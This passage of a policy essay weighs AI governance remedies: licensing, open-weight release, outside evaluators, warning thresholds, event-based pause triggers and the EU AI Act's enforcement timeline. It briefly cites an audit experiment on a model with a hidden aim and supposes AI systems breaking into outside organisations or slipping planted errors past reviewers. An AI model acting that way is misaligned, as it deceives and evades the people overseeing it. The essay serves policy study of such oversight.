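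Licensing is also the most likely of these remedies to entrench itself. Licensed companies would benefit from keeping rivals out and would have money to defend the system. Researchers might need the agency's permission to study the models it had approved. A minister who controlled the agency could refuse licences to companies that annoyed him. Kapoor and Narayanan already see worrying signs of such control in the US government's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Licensing would be safer if companies could appeal to an independent court, the agency had to publish its reasons, and the system expired unless legislators renewed it.

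**Open-weight release** is hard to classify because it can't be undone but also spreads power. Once people have copied a model's weights, nobody can recall them, even if the model turns out to help people make a virus. But release lets outside researchers study the model, and a newspaper can run it without asking a company or a minister. It also makes it less likely that a small group inside one company will have the only powerful system.

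Release therefore makes a faulty AI system harder to remove but may make it easier to remove a bad government. Which effect matters more depends on the model. The gain in independence seems worth the risk for a model that mainly writes software and summarises documents, but not for one that gives real help with biological weapons. A delay is a reasonable compromise for uncertain cases, because a developer can't take a model back after releasing it. However, leaders who benefit from exclusive access would have a reason to keep extending the delay, so somebody outside the company should decide when it ends.

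**Outside evaluators** help people notice faults that a company has missed or would rather not disclose. They need deep access, as the experiment with the hidden aim showed, and an audit duty such as Illinois's makes it harder for a company to turn them away. Evaluators can't remove anything themselves, so they need either a regulator who will act on an unfavorable report or permission to publish it.

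How truthfully auditors report depends a lot on who pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. AI companies that choose their own evaluators could create the same problem.

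Evaluation could become entrenched if a few firms did all of it and nobody else knew how. They would probably use similar tests, so they might all miss the same fault, as the courts did with Horizon's figures. Regulators can reduce this risk by rotating the firms and paying newcomers to re-examine models that have already passed.

Some remedies are easier to reverse than others. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later officials reversed the restrictions. By contrast, Kapoor and Narayanan observe that bombings after the invention of dynamite contributed to the growth of FBI surveillance, which Americans came to accept. One likely reason for the difference is that software companies knew what the encryption rules were costing them and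 could sue, whereas people under secret surveillance usually don't know they have anything to complain about.

### False alarms and missed ones

How readily a government should act on warnings depends on the kind of harm. Acting on every warning will stop many useful projects, but waiting for proof will sometimes mean acting too late.

Suppose a three-month pause does 2 units of harm whether or not the warning is right. If nobody pauses and the danger is real, the danger does 6 units of harm a year. Working institutions would find and fix a recoverable harm within a year, so the pause is worthwhile if the chance of real danger is above one third (2/6). A harm that disabled those institutions might last 30 years and add up to 180 units, so the pause would be worthwhile at a chance of just over 1% (2/180).

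This arithmetic is the reason to prefer prevention for self-entrenching harms, but it is easy to abuse. If a 1% chance of harm is enough to trigger a warning, about 99 in 100 such warnings will be false, and companies and voters would soon stop taking them seriously. Anyone who wanted to ban a rival's product could also try to describe it as a threat to democracy.

The low threshold also applies only to a temporary remedy. Suppose the government responds with an emergency power that nobody can later take away, and this power also does 6 units of harm a year for 30 years. Using it isn't worthwhile even if the warning is certainly right, because the country would only exchange one lasting harm for another. So the less likely the danger, the easier the government's response should be to reverse.

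Kapoor and Narayanan would object to the percentages. In their 2025 essay, they argue that estimates of AI risk have no good foundation, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Experts' figures often differ by a factor of ten or more. If one expert says 0.3% and another says 5%, policymakers can't use a 1% threshold to decide whether to pause.

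Triggers based on events avoid some of this difficulty. A government could promise an inquiry whenever an AI system breaks into an outside organisation, or a pause in a model's use whenever planted errors get past more than half of its human reviewers. People can check whether these events have happened without agreeing on the chance of a catastrophe. But someone still has to choose the events, and an unforeseen danger might not set off any trigger.

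### Is there enough time?

Institutions have more time to respond to some harms than to others. Doctors are losing skills and local newspapers are losing readers over years, so a government can measure the damage and respond. Attackers, or plotters inside an AI company, can act much faster. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones, so keeping a dangerous capability inside one company would give defenders only that much time.

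AI may also speed up AI research. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international agreements, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Fist, Khan and colleagues examined the employees' claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but thought its effect on AI's capabilities was less clear. They recommend preparing for an agreement without yet signing one. For example, the United States could use its talks with China to work out how each side might check that the other was keeping to an agreement. This preserves the option to slow down later, and very little is lost if nobody needs it.

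Governments are much slower than this when they have to create new powers. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT, but could not fine makers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed most of the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). High-risk uses include AI in courts, policing and public benefits, so the delay affects some of the institutions that most need protection.

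Officials can move quickly once they have the powers. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within four weeks of these powers taking effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August.

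Some of the requests covered security and independent evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can examine a model itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Asking questions is an early stage of correction, and the later stages will be harder. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face severe consequences. If the Commission fears tariffs, it may find faults and then decide not to punish them. Campaigners therefore urged it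 to use its powers early, and Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI expects the first three to six months to "set the tone for years".

Large fines may not be the best measure of success. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the data-protection company Veeam, expects more orders to correct faults than big fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner can show that it complies could hurt a business more than a fine. Such an order also fits the correction test better, because it takes a faulty system out of use while the fault is still there.

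The slow diffusion of AI therefore helps governments only if they use the time to create powers they can exercise at short notice. Officials in Brussels could write to AI companies within a month because legislators had already spent years debating who would have the authority to do so. A parliament that waits for the first clear case of a self-entrenching harm before it starts drafting a law would have to finish it while the people it was meant to restrain were in power.
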